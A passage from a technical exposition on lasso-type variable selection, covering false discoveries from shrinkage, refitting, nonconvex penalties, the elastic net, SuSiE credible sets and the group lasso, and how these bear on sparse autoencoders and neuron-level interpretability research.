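The lasso also selects false predictors when the predictors are independent and the true effects are very strong. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent Gaussian predictors. Two hundred had a true coefficient of 4, the other 800 had no effect, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. As λ fell, the lasso selected about 32 true predictors on average before the first false one. By the time it had selected all 200, about 15% of its selections were false. In each of 100 runs, the lasso selected at least 22 false predictors before the last true one.

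Ordinary least squares can be used here because $n$ exceeds $p$ by ten, and its 200 largest coefficients belong, with virtually no errors, to the 200 true predictors. Because there are so few extra observations, the estimates are typically off by about 0.3, but this is small compared with the true predictors' coefficients of 4. The data therefore contained enough information to find the right set.

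### Shrinkage as noise

The false selections occur because shrinkage leaves part of each selected predictor's effect in the residual, and irrelevant predictors correlate with these leftovers by chance. Su and colleagues call the leftovers "shrinkage noise". The same cause accounts for most of Wainwright's formula.

With $s$ relevant predictors selected, and allowing for chance correlations among them too, the covariance of an irrelevant predictor with the residual is roughly a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation

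$$\lambda\sqrt{\frac{s}{n-s}}.$$

For $s$ = 200 and $n$ = 1,010, that standard deviation is about 0.5λ. An irrelevant predictor enters when its covariance exceeds λ, or about two standard deviations, which has a probability of 4.4%. About 35 of the 800 irrelevant predictors should enter, making up 15% of the 235 selected, as in the simulation. The penalty λ cancels out and the size of the true effects doesn't appear in the calculation, so effects a hundred times as strong would give about the same false share.

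This calculation is rough, because false predictors change the residual once they are in the model. Su and colleagues prove an exact result for a regime they call linear sparsity, in which the number of predictors grows while a fixed fraction ε of them stays relevant and $n/p$ approaches a constant δ. If the lasso has found a share $u$ of the true predictors, the false share of its selections is at least

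$$q^*(u)=\frac{2(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(-t)}{2(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(-t)+\varepsilon u},$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function and $t$ is a threshold that depends on $u$, ε and δ. The bound holds even without noise, and even if the analyst chooses λ after looking at the data. With fewer observations, the lasso may not find all the true predictors at any λ. For δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.15, it finds at most about 68% of them.

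Lasso-penalised logistic regression, the usual method for selecting neurons, has the same problem, according to Su and colleagues. Ranking predictors by their individual correlations with the response also has this problem, because the effects of the other true predictors act as noise.

### Sparser problems

These results are consistent with the theorems that guarantee exact recovery. Wainwright's formula requires about 2,900 observations for 200 relevant predictors among 1,000, and the simulation had 1,010. Under linear sparsity, the required number of observations grows like $p\log p$ but the available number grows only like $p$, so the shortfall is worse in larger problems. The recovery theorems avoid this shortfall by assuming that the fraction of relevant predictors shrinks towards zero as $p$ grows.

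Su and colleagues also tried a much sparser case, with 250 observations and 1,000 predictors, of which 18 were relevant. The number of observations was close to Wainwright's threshold of 267. Without noise, some λ selected exactly the right set in 75% of runs, and once all the true predictors had been selected, an average of 1.7% of the selected predictors were false. With noise, and true coefficients about nine times its standard deviation, that average was 13.4%.

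Meinshausen and Yu's guarantee that the lasso selects at most a constant multiple of $s$ predictors may still allow many false selections. Zhang and Huang (2008), in *The Sparsity and Bias of the LASSO Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, proved a similar bound of $(2+4C)s$, where $C$ is at least 1 and measures the imbalance that correlations among the predictors create. Even at $C = 1$, this bound allows $6s$ selections, five-sixths of them false.

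### Refitting, reweighting and nonconvex penalties

The simplest repair is the least-squares refit that Javanmard and Montanari use. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, use a version called the relaxed lasso, which averages the two fits:

$$\hat\beta^{\text{relax}}=\gamma\,\hat\beta^{\text{lasso}}+(1-\gamma)\,\hat\beta^{\text{LS}},\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1.$$

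With γ = 0 this is the plain refit. Refitting doesn't change the order in which predictors enter, so the list at a given λ contains the same false predictors. But if all 200 true predictors are in the model, refitting moves the false coefficients close to zero, which makes them easier to discard. Refitting also makes a large λ hurt prediction less, so an analyst who tunes for prediction gets a shorter list. Refitting fails if the lasso has missed a true predictor, because it can't add that predictor and may assign its effect to others.

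The adaptive lasso, which Zou proposed in 2006, instead gives each coefficient its own penalty:

$$\frac1{2n}\lVert y-X\beta\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\frac{|\beta_j|}{|\tilde\beta_j|^{\gamma}},\qquad \gamma>0,$$

where $\tilde\beta_j$ is a first estimate. Predictors that look strong in the first estimate get a light penalty and those that look weak a heavy one. This can also work where the irrepresentable condition fails, because a false predictor's first estimate approaches zero as data accumulate and its penalty therefore grows without limit. The method needs a good first estimate. Zou used least squares, which isn't available when $p$ exceeds $n$. The lasso can supply the first estimate instead, but as Fan and Lv point out, a coefficient that starts at zero then gets an infinite penalty and can never return.

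SCAD ("smoothly clipped absolute deviation") and MCP ("minimax concave penalty") need no separate first estimate. Each replaces $\lambda|\beta_j|$ with a penalty that flattens out as the coefficient grows. For a coefficient of absolute size $t$, the slopes are

$$p'_{\text{SCAD}}(t)=\begin{cases}\lambda & t\le\lambda\\[2pt] \dfrac{\max(a\lambda-t,\,0)}{a-1} & t>\lambda\end{cases}\qquad\qquad p'_{\text{MCP}}(t)=\max\!\left(\lambda-\frac ta,\;0\right).$$

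Both penalties behave like the lasso near zero. Beyond $a\lambda$ their slope is zero, so they do not shrink large coefficients. Analysts often use $a = 3.7$ for SCAD.

The drawback is that neither penalty is convex. *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty* (2010) explains that this is unavoidable. The penalty needs a positive slope at zero to set small coefficients to zero, and the slope must later vanish to leave large ones unshrunk, but the slope of a convex penalty never falls. The function to be minimised can therefore have several local minima, and an algorithm may stop at a bad one. One common algorithm solves a series of weighted lassos, with each coefficient's weight equal to the slope of the penalty at its current estimate. If it starts from zero, the first round is the ordinary lasso. Coefficients at zero get the weight λ in the next round, so they can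 become nonzero again, unlike in the adaptive lasso.

### Best subset selection

Best subset selection minimises $\lVert y-X\beta\rVert^2$ with at most $k$ nonzero coefficients and does not shrink them. The closely related L0 penalty adds a fixed amount to the objective for each nonzero coefficient, whatever its size. Su and colleagues prove that under linear sparsity, with equal and very strong effects and more observations than relevant predictors, regression with an L0 penalty selects all the true predictors, and the share of false selections approaches zero. They expect the same of well-tuned SCAD and MCP but do not prove it.

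With a single predictor, each of these methods becomes a rule for adjusting the least-squares estimate. The table uses λ = 1 and, for best subset, a penalty that puts the cutoff at 1.

| Least-squares estimate | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Adaptive lasso (γ = 1, weighted by the same estimate) | 0 | 0.83 | 2.67 | 4.8 |
| SCAD ($a$ = 3.7) | 0 | 0.5 | 2.59 | 5 |
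| MCP ($a$ = 2) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Refitted lasso or best subset | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |

In the last row, a tiny change in the data can push the estimate across the cutoff and make the result jump from 0 to 1. With several correlated predictors, the refitted lasso and best subset usually differ, because best subset compares whole combinations of predictors.

That comparison takes a lot of computation. Hastie and colleagues gave a commercial solver three minutes for each subset size. With 1,000 predictors, it could confirm the best subset for fewer than two of the 50 sizes on average.

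Best subset also predicts worse than the lasso when the signal is weak, because the subset that fits best partly fits the noise and best subset keeps its coefficients at full size. Shrinkage reduces the resulting error. Hastie and colleagues varied the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance that the true model explains divided by the variance of the noise. With 500 observations, 100 moderately correlated predictors and five relevant ones, best subset predicted better than the lasso only above a ratio of about 0.42, where the true model explains 30% of the variance. With 1,000 predictors and at most 100 observations, it often did not beat the lasso at any ratio tested, although the time limit may have held it back. The relaxed lasso, which can shrink coefficients when the signal is weak and stop shrinking them when it is strong, did as well as the best method in nearly all settings. These results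 concern prediction, and Hastie and colleagues caution that the methods might rank differently on how well they recover the support.

### Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder that applies the lasso's L1 penalty to its latents shrinks their activations in the same way. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single latent whose correct activation is 1. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, training chooses the activation $f$ that minimises $(1-f)^2+f$, which is ½. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the general rule for an isolated concept, which is again soft thresholding.

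Three designs from 2024 separate the choice of latents from their size. Gated autoencoders compute two scores for each latent,

$$f=\mathbb 1[\pi_{\text{gate}}>0]\odot\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{mag}}),$$

where both scores are linear functions of the activation. The first decides whether the latent is active and the second how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate score. Because a step function gives no gradient to learn from, the gate score must also reconstruct the activation by itself, using a frozen copy of the dictionary so that this task doesn't distort the dictionary. The design resembles refitting, since a penalised step chooses and an unpenalised one estimates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that it removed the overall shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction.

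JumpReLU autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, use one score $\pi_j$ and a learned threshold $\theta_j$ for each latent:

$$f_j=\begin{cases}\pi_j & \pi_j>\theta_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The training loss includes an L0 penalty, which adds λ for every active latent. The rule is the one in the last row of the table, with a separate threshold for each latent. Slightly raising a threshold switches off the activations just above it. Each one switched off lowers the penalty by λ but usually worsens the reconstruction. Training estimates this tradeoff from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold.

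TopK autoencoders keep the $k$ latents with the highest scores and set the rest to zero, without a sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Like best subset selection, the method fixes the number of variables selected, but the encoder scores each latent only once and never compares combinations. The method also uses the same number of latents for every token, which the team thinks is probably suboptimal.

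Best subset's weakness at low signal probably matters little for sparse autoencoders. For instance, the autoencoder in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explained 99.8% of the variance in held-out activations. It still used a plain L1 penalty, as did *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026). *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) used TopK specifically to avoid shrinkage, and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the adaptive lasso's weights instead.

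### How much of the problem was shrinkage

In a regression the predictors are given, but an autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions under the penalty. The penalty may therefore make the directions worse, which correcting the activations afterwards would not fix. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues tested this by freezing the directions of an L1 autoencoder and learning only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the gated design's advantage, so most of that advantage seems to come from better directions.

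Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues ran a test closer to the relaxed lasso, which they cite as a precedent. They kept the set of active latents for each token and chose new values to minimise the reconstruction error. The values rose on average in L1 autoencoders but not in TopK ones, and refitting closed only part of the gap between the designs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found a larger benefit in a toy network that represents 32 artificial concepts in 8 dimensions, where refitting raised the L1 activations by 22.5% and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. The two studies of language models are better evidence for real networks, where the dictionary is much harder to learn.

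Shrinkage noise could also cause false selections in sparse coding if too many latents are active. Wainwright's formula implies that an exact lasso could recover at most about 31 active latents in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, using a dictionary of 131,072 random directions. Some of the comparisons by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used 128 active latents. With 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 directions, the limit is about 177. Real dictionaries contain correlated directions, which probably lowers these limits.

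Removing shrinkage doesn't make latents much easier to understand. Raters who didn't know which design a latent came from scored gated latents only 0.13 points higher than L1 latents on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could be due to chance. JumpReLU and TopK latents were about as interpretable as gated ones, but both designs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did. In JumpReLU autoencoders, these frequently active latents tended to be harder to interpret, though they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

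Concepts that occur together also remain a problem. Suppose every mention of Paris activates the concept "city" and a concept specific to Paris. One latent that combines both directions can reconstruct the activation, so the "city" latent can stay inactive on Paris. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduces this failure, called feature absorption, in small artificial examples and traces it to co-occurrence and the pressure for sparsity. Penalizing the number of active latents instead of the sum of their sizes doesn't remove the incentive, since one latent still incurs a smaller penalty than two.

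A dictionary can also contain the right direction without detecting the concept. Bal found that in a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 concepts had a closely matching direction whose latent never fired when the concept was present. The usual measure of a match ignores sign, so a latent can count as a match even if it points in exactly the opposite direction from the concept. TopK recovered all 22 directions with $k$ = 4 but only 11% of them with $k$ = 13, even though reconstruction was far better with $k$ = 13. TopK autoencoders also don't learn the same latents every time. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that a small penalty on squared weights increased the share of latents common to three training runs.

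## Correlated predictors and the elastic net

If two predictors are identical, no regression can determine which of them matters, yet the lasso often selects just one. Take the earlier example of a single observation with response 6 and two predictors that both equal 1. With λ = 1, the lasso minimises

$$\tfrac12(6-\beta_1-\beta_2)^2+|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|.$$

If neither coefficient is negative, the lasso objective depends only on their sum, and the best sum is 5. The solutions (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2.5, 2.5) all reach the minimum of 5.5. The penalty does rule out pairs like (100, −95), whose large coefficients nearly cancel.

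The solution the analyst sees depends on the software. Coordinate descent starting from zero raises the first coefficient to 5. The residual is then 1, which doesn't exceed λ, so the second coefficient stays at zero. If the columns were in the opposite order, the other predictor would get the coefficient of 5. A squared penalty breaks the tie in favor of an equal split, because 5² + 0² is 25 and 2.5² + 2.5² is 12.5. For any given sum of the two coefficients, the equal split has the smallest sum of squares.

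Exact ties are rare in continuous data. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) shows that the lasso has a unique solution with probability one if the predictors come from a continuous distribution, whatever $n$ and $p$ are. When the solution isn't unique, solutions can differ even in which predictors they select. In one of the paper's examples, with five observations and ten predictors, one algorithm selected predictors 1 to 4 and another only 1 to 3. Latents of a sparse autoencoder could produce such ties because they are exactly zero on most inputs. If two latents are active only on the same single row of the dataset, standardising makes their columns identical.

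When two predictors are nearly identical, which one the lasso selects depends on noise instead. Suppose only $x_1$ is relevant, with a coefficient half as large as the noise's standard deviation, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.99 with it. As λ falls, the predictor with the larger covariance with the response enters first. With 100 observations, $x_2$ enters first in about 36% of datasets. With 4,000 observations, this drops to about 1%, but it is still 24% if the correlation is 0.999.

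Predictors that are near copies of each other can also get large coefficients of opposite sign. In the diabetes data that Hesterberg and colleagues use, two blood-serum measurements have a correlation of 0.90. They enter the lasso path late, and their coefficients then grow quickly in opposite directions, so their effects largely cancel. In small samples, even independent predictors can be strongly correlated by chance. With 50 observations of 1,000 independent predictors, a given predictor typically has a sample correlation of about 0.46 with at least one other. Fan and Lv warn that a few such predictors together can take the place of a relevant one.

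### The elastic net

The lasso also always has a solution that selects at most $n$ predictors, where $n$ is the number of observations. Suppose a solution selected more than $n$. Their columns have only $n$ entries each, so some weighted combination of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. Adding a small multiple of these weights to the coefficients changes no prediction. It can't change the penalty either, because if adding it raised the penalty, subtracting it would lower it, and the solution would not have been optimal. One can therefore keep moving the coefficients this way until one of them reaches zero, and repeat until at most $n$ are nonzero. A unique solution must therefore already have at most $n$ nonzero coefficients.

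Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, considered this limit and the arbitrary choice among correlated predictors serious defects for gene studies. Genes in the same biological pathway often have correlated activity, and a biologist would want to see all of them. Their elastic net adds a squared penalty to the lasso:

$$\tfrac12\lVert y-X\beta\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j|+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2,$$

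where each column of $X$ has length 1. (They leave out both factors of ½, which doubles λ₁ but not λ₂.) With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, the two identical predictors each get a coefficient of 2.

Adding $p$ artificial observations to the data turns the elastic net into a lasso. The $j$th of these has the value $\sqrt{\lambda_2}$ for predictor $j$, zero for every other predictor, and a response of zero. The lasso then has $n+p$ observations, so the elastic net can select all $p$ predictors.

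Zou and Hastie also proved that correlated predictors get similar coefficients. If two selected predictors have positive coefficients, the optimality conditions are $x_i^\top r=\lambda_1+\lambda_2\hat\beta_i$ and the same for $j$, where $r$ is the residual. Subtracting one from the other gives $\lambda_2(\hat\beta_i-\hat\beta_j)=(x_i-x_j)^\top r$. Two columns of length 1 with correlation ρ are $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ apart, and the residual is no longer than $y$, so

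$$|\hat\beta_i-\hat\beta_j|\le\frac{\lVert y\rVert}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

They state the result for coefficients of the same sign, but the argument also works if one of them is zero. So if λ₂ is large enough, a predictor with a large coefficient can't have a near copy whose coefficient is zero.

The elastic net's two penalties both shrink the coefficients. With uncorrelated predictors, it subtracts λ₁ from each estimate and then divides by 1 + λ₂, so if both penalties are 1, an estimate of 3 becomes 1, compared with 2 for the lasso. Zou and Hastie call this version naive and multiply its coefficients by 1 + λ₂, which doesn't change which predictors are selected. This correction exactly undoes the division when predictors are uncorrelated, but it can overshoot when they are correlated. With λ₂ = 2, the identical predictors get 1.25 each before the correction and 3.75 after it, so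 they predict 7.5 when the response is 6. An analyst who tunes both penalties can partly offset this with a larger λ₁.

The corrected elastic net is equivalent to a lasso that divides every correlation between predictors by 1 + λ₂. If λ₂ is very large, those correlations have almost no effect, and the method selects each predictor by its own covariance with the response. For the prostate cancer data, cross-validation chose λ₂ = 1,000, which is close to this extreme. The elastic net's test error was 24% lower than the lasso's, but the test set had only 30 patients. In this case the elastic net effectively ranked predictors one at a time, which can miss important ones.

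Zou and Hastie's best-known example classifies two types of leukaemia using data on 7,129 genes from 72 patients, 38 for training and 34 for testing. The elastic net selected 45 genes, more than the 38 a lasso could have selected, and classified all 34 test patients correctly. Four other methods used between 21 and 50 genes and made one to four errors. Zero errors in 34 is compatible with a true error rate of 8%, so the test barely separates the elastic net from the better competitors. It also doesn't show that the 45 genes are the right ones, since much shorter lists did almost as well. The grouping bound offers little support here, because cross-validation chose λ₂ = 0.01. At that value, the bound is tighter than the limit the objective already implies only for genes with a correlation above 0.995.

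### Limits of the elastic net

The elastic net has an irrepresentable condition of its own. Zhu, Adjakossa and colleagues (2021), in *Sign Consistency of the Generalized Elastic Net Estimator*, give a version that, in the notation used here, requires some λ₁ and λ₂ for which

$$\left|C_{jS}\,(C_{SS}+\lambda_2 I)^{-1}\!\left(\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S)+\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\beta_S\right)\right|<1\quad\text{for every irrelevant } j.$$

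When λ₂ = 0, this is the lasso's condition. A positive λ₂ makes the inverse smaller, which helps satisfy the condition, but it also shrinks the relevant coefficients further and leaves more of their effect in the residual.

The earlier worked example had two independent relevant predictors with coefficients of 3 and an irrelevant one with a correlation of 0.6 with each. The left-hand side is then

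$$\frac{1.2\,(1+3\lambda_2/\lambda_1)}{1+\lambda_2}.$$

It can fall below 1 only if λ₁ is above 3.6. But once λ₁ reaches 3, the relevant predictors can no longer enter, so no pair of penalties selects the right set. Jia and Yu (2010), in *On Model Selection Consistency of the Elastic Net When p ≫ n*, find that when the lasso fails, the elastic net very likely fails too, though it can succeed in some cases. Their guarantee also needs $n$ to grow faster than $s\log(p-s)$, so it does not relax the lasso's data requirements.

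Zhu and colleagues propose a different squared penalty, $\beta^\top\Sigma\beta$, where Σ is the true correlation matrix of the predictors. In their simulations, with 200 to 600 observations and as many predictors, this penalty selected fewer irrelevant predictors than the elastic net, and both methods found all the relevant ones. The advantage should disappear with plenty of data, because once the sample correlations match Σ, the new penalty only rescales the lasso's coefficients and selects the same predictors. The penalty is therefore unlikely to help an interpretability researcher who can generate many more observations.

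When the elastic net selects a whole correlated group, it doesn't show which members matter. One of Zou and Hastie's simulations had three groups of five near copies and 25 unrelated predictors. The elastic net selected 16 predictors in the median run, while the lasso selected 11. All 15 grouped predictors were relevant by design, so selecting whole groups was correct. If only one member of each group had been relevant, selecting all three groups would have meant 12 false selections out of 15. Spreading weight across a group makes the most sense when its members are noisy measurements of the same hidden quantity, because their average is more accurate than any one of them.

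### Reporting a set of alternatives

An analyst can instead report that at least one of several predictors matters and that the data don't determine which. A simple way to do this is to cluster the predictors by correlation before the regression. The analyst replaces each cluster with a representative, such as its average or one member, runs the lasso on the representatives, and reports the whole cluster behind each one it selects. In the opening example there would be one representative, with a coefficient of 5, and the report would name both predictors. (If the groups are known in advance, the group lasso can select them whole.)

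This requires deciding how many clusters to form and where to draw their boundaries. Hierarchical testing avoids choosing a single level by arranging the predictors in a tree and testing large clusters before their parts. But as Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, the tree still restricts the possible answers. If it joins predictors 2 and 3 first, the method can never report "1 or 2", only "1, 2 or 3".

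Wang and colleagues developed their alternative, SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), for fine mapping, the search for the genetic variants that cause differences in a trait. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so many pairs of variants have correlations above 0.99, and some pairs are identical in every person studied. SuSiE reports credible sets. A 95% credible set has at least a 95% probability, given the data and the model, of containing at least one predictor with a nonzero coefficient.

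SuSiE writes the coefficients as a sum of $L$ vectors,

$$\beta=\sum_{l=1}^{L}b_l,$$

each with exactly one nonzero entry. If there is only one effect, the calculation is easy. The method fits a separate regression on each predictor, measures how much better the data fit with that predictor than with none, and converts the results to probabilities that add up to 1. For several effects, it subtracts the current estimates of all the others, computes the probabilities for one effect from what remains, and cycles through the effects until the answers settle. To form a 95% credible set for an effect, it adds predictors in order of probability until their total reaches 95%.

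Suppose variants 1 and 2 are identical in every patient and only variant 1 affects the trait. Regressing the trait on either variant gives the same result, so with enough data each gets a probability of 0.5 and all other variants get almost none. Neither reaches 95% alone, so the credible set is {1, 2}. If the two variants are only nearly identical, their probabilities can be unequal. With a wide prior on the size of the effect, two estimates that lie 6 and 5 standard errors from zero would get probabilities of about 0.996 and 0.004, and the set would contain only the variant whose estimate is 6 standard errors from zero.

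If we add variants 3 and 4, which are also identical to each other, and only 4 has an effect, the elastic net selects all four variants. The credible sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} show that variant 1 is an alternative to 2 and not to 3, which a probability of 0.5 for each variant doesn't show. Methods that limit the share of false selections among individual variants report nothing here, because no single variant is certain enough. Significance tests applied after selection can be worse, because if the lasso happens to select variant 2, its coefficient may be highly significant.

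SuSiE can also correct the kind of error that the lasso made in the worked example. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, the variant with the strongest individual association had no effect but was moderately correlated with two variants that had effects. After one cycle, SuSiE had a credible set that included the variant with no effect. After ten cycles, it had two credible sets, one of 3 variants and one of 37. Each set contained a variant with an effect, and neither contained the one without.

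Wang and colleagues ran thousands of simulations on the real genotypes of 574 people. When one variant had a true effect, 98% of the 95% credible sets contained it, and the median set had three variants. When five variants had effects, 90% of the sets contained at least one of them, and the median set had seven variants. Together, those sets captured only 37% of the true variants, so a variant's absence from every set is weak evidence that it has no effect. Hierarchical testing captured 24%, with a median cluster of 54 variants.

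In a study of gene splicing in 87 people, SuSiE found 2,652 credible sets, of which only 457 contained a single variant. A lasso that selected one variant for each signal would have hidden the uncertainty in the other 83% of sets. Geneticists still sometimes need one variant for each signal, and *Variant selection to maximize variance explained in cis-Mendelian randomization* (2026) takes the most probable member of each set. This method again picks a representative from each cluster, but it does so after the uncertainty has been measured.

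Credible sets depend on the model and the algorithm. In an example Wang and colleagues built with two effects that nearly cancel, SuSiE found neither because adding one alone makes the fit worse. They also saw SuSiE fail to converge properly with 200 effects among 1,000 predictors. *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases* (2023) reports that the sets sometimes overlapped. The researchers reran the method with a maximum of two to ten sets and kept the largest number at which no two sets contained correlated variants.

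### From gene variants to neurons

Interpretability researchers adopted the elastic net early. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues used it to find neurons associated with linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, in recurrent translation and language models. A neuron here meant one coordinate of a hidden state. They trained a logistic classifier with both the lasso and ridge penalties and ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. They chose the elastic net because they wanted to find groups of neurons as well as individual ones, and the lasso tends to keep only one of a correlated group.

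They set both penalties to 0.00001 after a search based mainly on accuracy. Accuracy gave little guidance on how far to spread the weight across correlated neurons, since with λ₁ at the chosen value, raising λ₂ from zero to 0.0001 only changed it from 93.41% to 93.37%. The grouping bound is inversely proportional to λ₂, so the small value they chose gives little assurance that correlated neurons will have similar weights.

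A larger λ₂ would create a different problem for the ranking, because each copy of a signal would rank lower the more copies the network contained. In the opening example with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, a single predictor gets a coefficient of 3.33, two identical ones get 2 each and ten get 0.48 each. An unrelated neuron could rank above all ten even if its covariance with the response were less than a third of theirs.

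Dalvi and colleagues tested their rankings by keeping only the top or bottom neurons and setting the rest to zero. This can show that the top neurons carry more information than the bottom ones, but not whether the top neurons are interchangeable. They also found that verbs involve more neurons than determiners such as "the". Many neurons may each add something about verbs, or many may carry the same information, and we can't tell which from the weights alone. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) present the same technique in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*.

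More recent lists also don't show which neurons can replace one another. Gao and colleagues' 2025 study of hallucination neurons used one lasso selection. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) combined an elastic net with resampling, but how often a method selects each neuron doesn't by itself show this. A credible set would support a more limited claim, for example that at least one of neuron 512 in layer 9 and neuron 3,040 in layer 11 helps to predict false answers, given the other neurons in the model.

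Computing such sets looks feasible. SuSiE took 43 seconds on 1,000 observations of 50,000 predictors with up to ten effects. Its time per cycle is proportional to the number of observations and the number of predictors, so 4,000 observations of 348,160 neurons should take about 20 minutes if the number of cycles stays similar. The assumptions are a bigger obstacle. *Benchmarking Sparse Variable Selection Methods for Genomic Data Analyses* (2026) lists a default maximum of ten effects, whereas a concept may depend on hundreds of neurons. SuSiE also fits a linear model to a numerical response. This often works for yes-or-no traits in genetics because the effects are small, but a good probe predicts its label almost perfectly. The stated 95% coverage would therefore need checking, for instance with artificial responses generated from real activations.

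A researcher with a credible set of neurons can narrow it down by ablation, an option geneticists rarely have. If two neurons have identical activations on every input in the dataset, no regression can separate them, but they usually write different vectors to the network's output. Ablating each one separately, and then both together, can show whether one of them drives the behaviour or whether either is enough. These ablations test the neurons' causal role in the network rather than their association with the label.

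For latents, a set of alternatives is appropriate when two dictionary directions are nearly parallel, or when two latents are active on the same inputs. It is not appropriate for feature absorption. In the earlier example, the "city" latent and the Paris latent are active on different inputs, so a probe for cities needs both. SuSiE should report two separate sets if there are enough mentions of Paris to detect the second effect.

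## Selecting whole groups with the group lasso

Sometimes an analyst knows before the regression which predictors belong together. Blood type, for instance, has four categories, so a regression represents it with three yes-or-no predictors. Keeping one of them and dropping the others makes little sense, because the result would depend on which category the analyst left out. The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin proposed in 2006, keeps or drops such a set as a whole. It minimises

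$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y-X\beta\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_g\sqrt{p_g}\,\lVert\beta_g\rVert,$$

where $\beta_g$ holds the coefficients of group $g$, $p_g$ is the number of predictors in the group, and $\lVert\beta_g\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. If every group has one member, this is the ordinary lasso. The weight $\sqrt{p_g}$ compensates for group size. Noise alone gives the vector of a group's covariances with the response a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{p_g/n}$, so without the weight, large groups would enter by chance more easily than small ones.

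If the predictors are uncorrelated, soft thresholding carries over from single coefficients to whole groups. Let $z$ be the vector of least-squares estimates for one group, and let $t=\lambda\sqrt{p_g}$. The group stays at zero unless the length of $z$ exceeds $t$, and otherwise the solution is $z$ shortened by $t$:

$$\hat\beta_g=\max\!\left(1-\frac{t}{\lVert z\rVert},\,0\right)z.$$

For example, if a group's estimates are $z = (3, 4)$, the length of $z$ is 5. A threshold of 1 multiplies both estimates by 0.8, giving (2.4, 3.2), and a threshold of 5 or more removes both. At a threshold of 3.5, the ordinary lasso returns (0, 0.5), while the group lasso returns (0.9, 1.2). Whether the group lasso selects a group depends only on the length of $z$, so rotating the coordinates within the group doesn't change the selection.

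### Choosing within groups and sharing members

A biologist might group genes by pathway, a set of genes that work together in one process. Often only a few genes in a pathway matter for a disease, but if the group lasso selects the pathway, it keeps every gene in it. The sparse group lasso adds the ordinary lasso penalty to the group penalty. With uncorrelated predictors, it soft-thresholds each estimate and then applies the group rule to the results. If both thresholds are 1, the estimates (0.5, 4) first become (0, 3) and then (0, 2), so the group stays but its first member drops out.

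Pathways also share genes. Suppose one pathway contains genes 1 and 2 and another contains genes 2 and 3. If the penalty sets the first pathway's coefficients to zero, only gene 3 is left in the second. The analyst can avoid this by giving gene 2 two identical columns, one for each pathway, so that dropping one pathway leaves the other complete. Gene 2's overall coefficient is then the sum of the coefficients on its two columns.

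### When grouping helps

Bach (2007), in *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning*, derived a group version of the irrepresentable condition. In the ordinary condition, each relevant predictor contributes the sign of its coefficient. Here each relevant group contributes the direction of its coefficient vector, $u_g=\beta_g/\lVert\beta_g\rVert$. With weights $w_g$, usually $\sqrt{p_g}$, the condition is

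$$\frac{1}{w_h}\left\lVert C_{hS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,(w_g u_g)_{g\in S}\right\rVert<1\quad\text{for every irrelevant group } h,$$

where $S$ now contains all members of the relevant groups. Bach proved that with a fixed number of groups, this is enough for the group lasso to find the right groups as data accumulate, if λ shrinks at a suitable rate. A weaker version that allows equality is necessary if the coefficients are also to converge to their true values. The proof doesn't require the linear model to be true, only that the best linear predictor uses few groups. This makes it more relevant to probes than most lasso theory.

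In the earlier worked example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were relevant and $x_3$ had a correlation of 0.6 with each. Now $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group and $x_3$ forms another. If the true coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 3, the left-hand side is 1.2, the same as for the lasso, so grouping doesn't help. If they are 3 and 0.3, it falls to 0.93 and the condition holds, whereas the lasso's total is still 1.2. The left-hand side also depends on the weights, and giving both groups the same weight would lower it from 1.2 to 0.85 when the coefficients are equal.

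Grouping can also make the coefficients more accurate. Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, considered a support that fits inside $g$ of $m$ groups, with $k$ predictors in those $g$ groups altogether. Under their assumptions, the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients is at most a constant times

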